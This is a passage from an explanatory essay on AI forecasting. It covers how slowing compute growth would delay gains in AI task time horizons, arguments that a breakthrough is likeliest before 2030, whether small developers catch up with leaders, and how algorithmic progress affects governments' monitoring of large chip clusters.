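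Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with compute along roughly the same slope in both families. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after an adjustment for how the developers had balanced data and model size. Ten times as much compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. But the gains flattened somewhat among the largest models, and most of the time horizons were inferred from other tests. The comparison also cannot test whether algorithms depend on experimental compute, because it holds algorithms fixed.

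The main scenario uses OpenAI's own spending forecast up to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and assumes that spending then keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate. It also assumes that computing power per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its old pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models reach one-week tasks about two years later than they would if the old trend continued. They complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay in reaching an 80% success rate on those tasks is seven years.

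Slower compute growth delays harder milestones more because more of the progress needed to reach them falls in the slow period. The delays also grow if returns to compute diminish. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that allowed for the flattening in their data, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

Several things would shorten the delays:

- **Progress that depends less on compute.** When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth cut growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The effect was small because they assumed that staff numbers grow only 1.6 times a year. AI systems that could do the work of researchers could grow in number much faster.
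- **Cheaper compute.** If computing power per dollar improves faster than it did from 2018 to 2025, the same spending buys more experiments and larger training runs.
- **A larger share for research.** For a while, a developer can move compute from serving customers to research.
- **Faster progress before the slowdown.** Any milestone that models reach before compute growth slows is not delayed at all.

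Events since the forecast make faster early progress look likely. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings longer. Even if the time horizon doubled only every seven months, models would reach one-month tasks around May 2028, about when the slowdown begins in the main scenario.

That score also counts against strict proportionality. Time horizons have risen faster than the seven-month trend, yet growth in the amount of compute added worldwide each year has not sped up. Developers may have moved more compute into training that lengthens time horizons, such as reasoning training, in which case part of the recent pace is a one-time gain. Alternatively, algorithms may have improved faster than the model allows.

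### Whether a breakthrough is likeliest before 2030

Some forecasters conclude that if AI makes a very large advance, it will probably do so while compute is still growing quickly. The best-known version of this argument is "this decade or bust", from *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected three kinds of growth to slow by about the early 2030s. Spending would approach the limit of what companies and even whole economies could afford, at between $100 billion and $1 trillion for one cluster of chips. Chip designers would already have made most of the gains available from specializing chips for AI. Algorithms would keep improving, but more slowly once most of the available talent and money had moved into AI. If artificial general intelligence had not arrived by then, he thought it might be a long way off.

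The philosopher Toby Ord expects the slowdown sooner. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and compute, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". One of those essays, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), argued that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, yields little improvement for the compute it uses. Developers could expand it very quickly while it was a small part of their training, but not once it became a large part.

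Suppose a breakthrough needs an unknown amount of effective compute, equally likely to lie anywhere within the next 12 factors of ten, a range chosen only for illustration. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold and covers 1.18 factors of ten each year. The chance of a breakthrough is then 10% in 2027 and, if none has happened yet, rises to 14% in 2030. Now suppose compute growth slows to a factor of 1.3 a year from 2031. The chance drops to 2.6% a year if algorithmic progress slows in proportion, but only to 8% if algorithms keep improving threefold a year.

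The calculation assumes that breakthroughs happen when training reaches a new scale, but they may instead depend on how many ideas researchers test, which would weaken the conclusion further. Even with flat spending, the stock of compute would be seven times larger after five years, so researchers could run more experiments each year than ever before. The yearly chance of a breakthrough could then be higher in the 2030s than now, unless good ideas became harder to find at least as quickly as experiments became cheaper. There are past examples of both kinds of breakthrough. The Transformer was a new design that researchers first tested at modest scale, while GPT-3's abilities came largely from making a known design much bigger.

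AI systems could take over the search for better algorithms before compute growth slows, which is the strongest reply to Aschenbrenner and Ord. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this feedback, in which AI helps improve AI, is still too weak to sustain itself. Whitfill and colleagues assume there is no such feedback and say that their forecast holds only until it takes over, if it ever does.

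Even if this reply is right, part of the original inference still holds. If developers need larger training runs to build AI systems capable of automating research, they are most likely to succeed during the years of fast scaling. The reply does change the forecast for the years afterwards, because progress would then slow much less, or speed up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that experts disagree about how long algorithms can keep improving at their historical pace, especially after 2030.

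### Whether smaller developers would catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* argues that small developers will, in an important sense, catch up with the leaders even if growth in the leaders' spending never slows. It compares a leader whose spending grows by a factor of 3.57 a year with a developer that spends $1,000 on every model. Both benefit from chips that improve by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms that improve by a factor of 2.8, so the small developer's effective compute grows by a factor of 3.92 a year even though its spending stays flat.

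At first the leader pulls ahead. Later, the gap narrows as both approach the lowest loss the scaling law allows. The gap is widest after 3.3 years with the exponent of 0.155, or after about ten years with an older estimate of 0.057. The evidence from actual models is mixed. Among models that customers could run for $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best scores on one test came much closer to the best scores overall. When Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson compared models by size instead, the gap seemed to stay constant or widen.

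Near the floor, a small difference in loss can still matter a lot. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the gap between large and small models always closes on measures with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a fixed test. On measures without one, the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. They give the example of a software engineer who checks an AI system's work every few hours and wants fewer errors. The difference between large and small models eventually stops mattering to her, but a second engineer, who wants the system to work alone for as long as possible, keeps benefiting from the largest model.

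Task length has no upper limit. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute could complete tasks about 23 times as long. If spending by both the leaders and small developers stayed constant, the ratio between the task lengths their models could complete would stay the same, but the models' success rates on any given task would still converge.

If the leader's spending levelled off, however, small developers would stop falling further behind in time. While that spending grows as *Meek Models* assumes, a developer with a fixed budget falls another 11 months behind every year. After the levelling-off, a developer with a thousandth of the leader's budget would be 5.1 years behind, the time shared progress takes to multiply its effective compute by 1,000. It could shorten that delay only by raising its budget, copying the leaders' methods or finding better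 ones of its own.

If algorithms slowed along with compute, the delay would grow again. If compute per dollar improved 1.3 times a year and algorithms about 1.2 times, a thousandfold combined gain would take 15.6 years. Small developers might also benefit less from new algorithms than the leaders do. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress since 2012 has cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 20 for training runs of 10^16 FLOP, compared with a factor of thousands for the largest runs of 2023.

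In practice the delay has often been much shorter. Fogelson and colleagues note that smaller, cheaper open-weight models have often matched expensive proprietary ones in less than a year. Some of these open-weight models come from large companies with budgets far above a thousandth of the leaders'.

The same arithmetic matters to governments that want to restrict dangerous AI by monitoring large clusters of chips. *The Closing Window* warns that better algorithms could eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a cluster too small to monitor. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the compute needed to train a given model falls a thousandfold in 6.3 years. If they improve 60-fold a year, that takes 1.7 years. If they improved only 1.2 times a year because compute growth had slowed, it would take almost 40 years.
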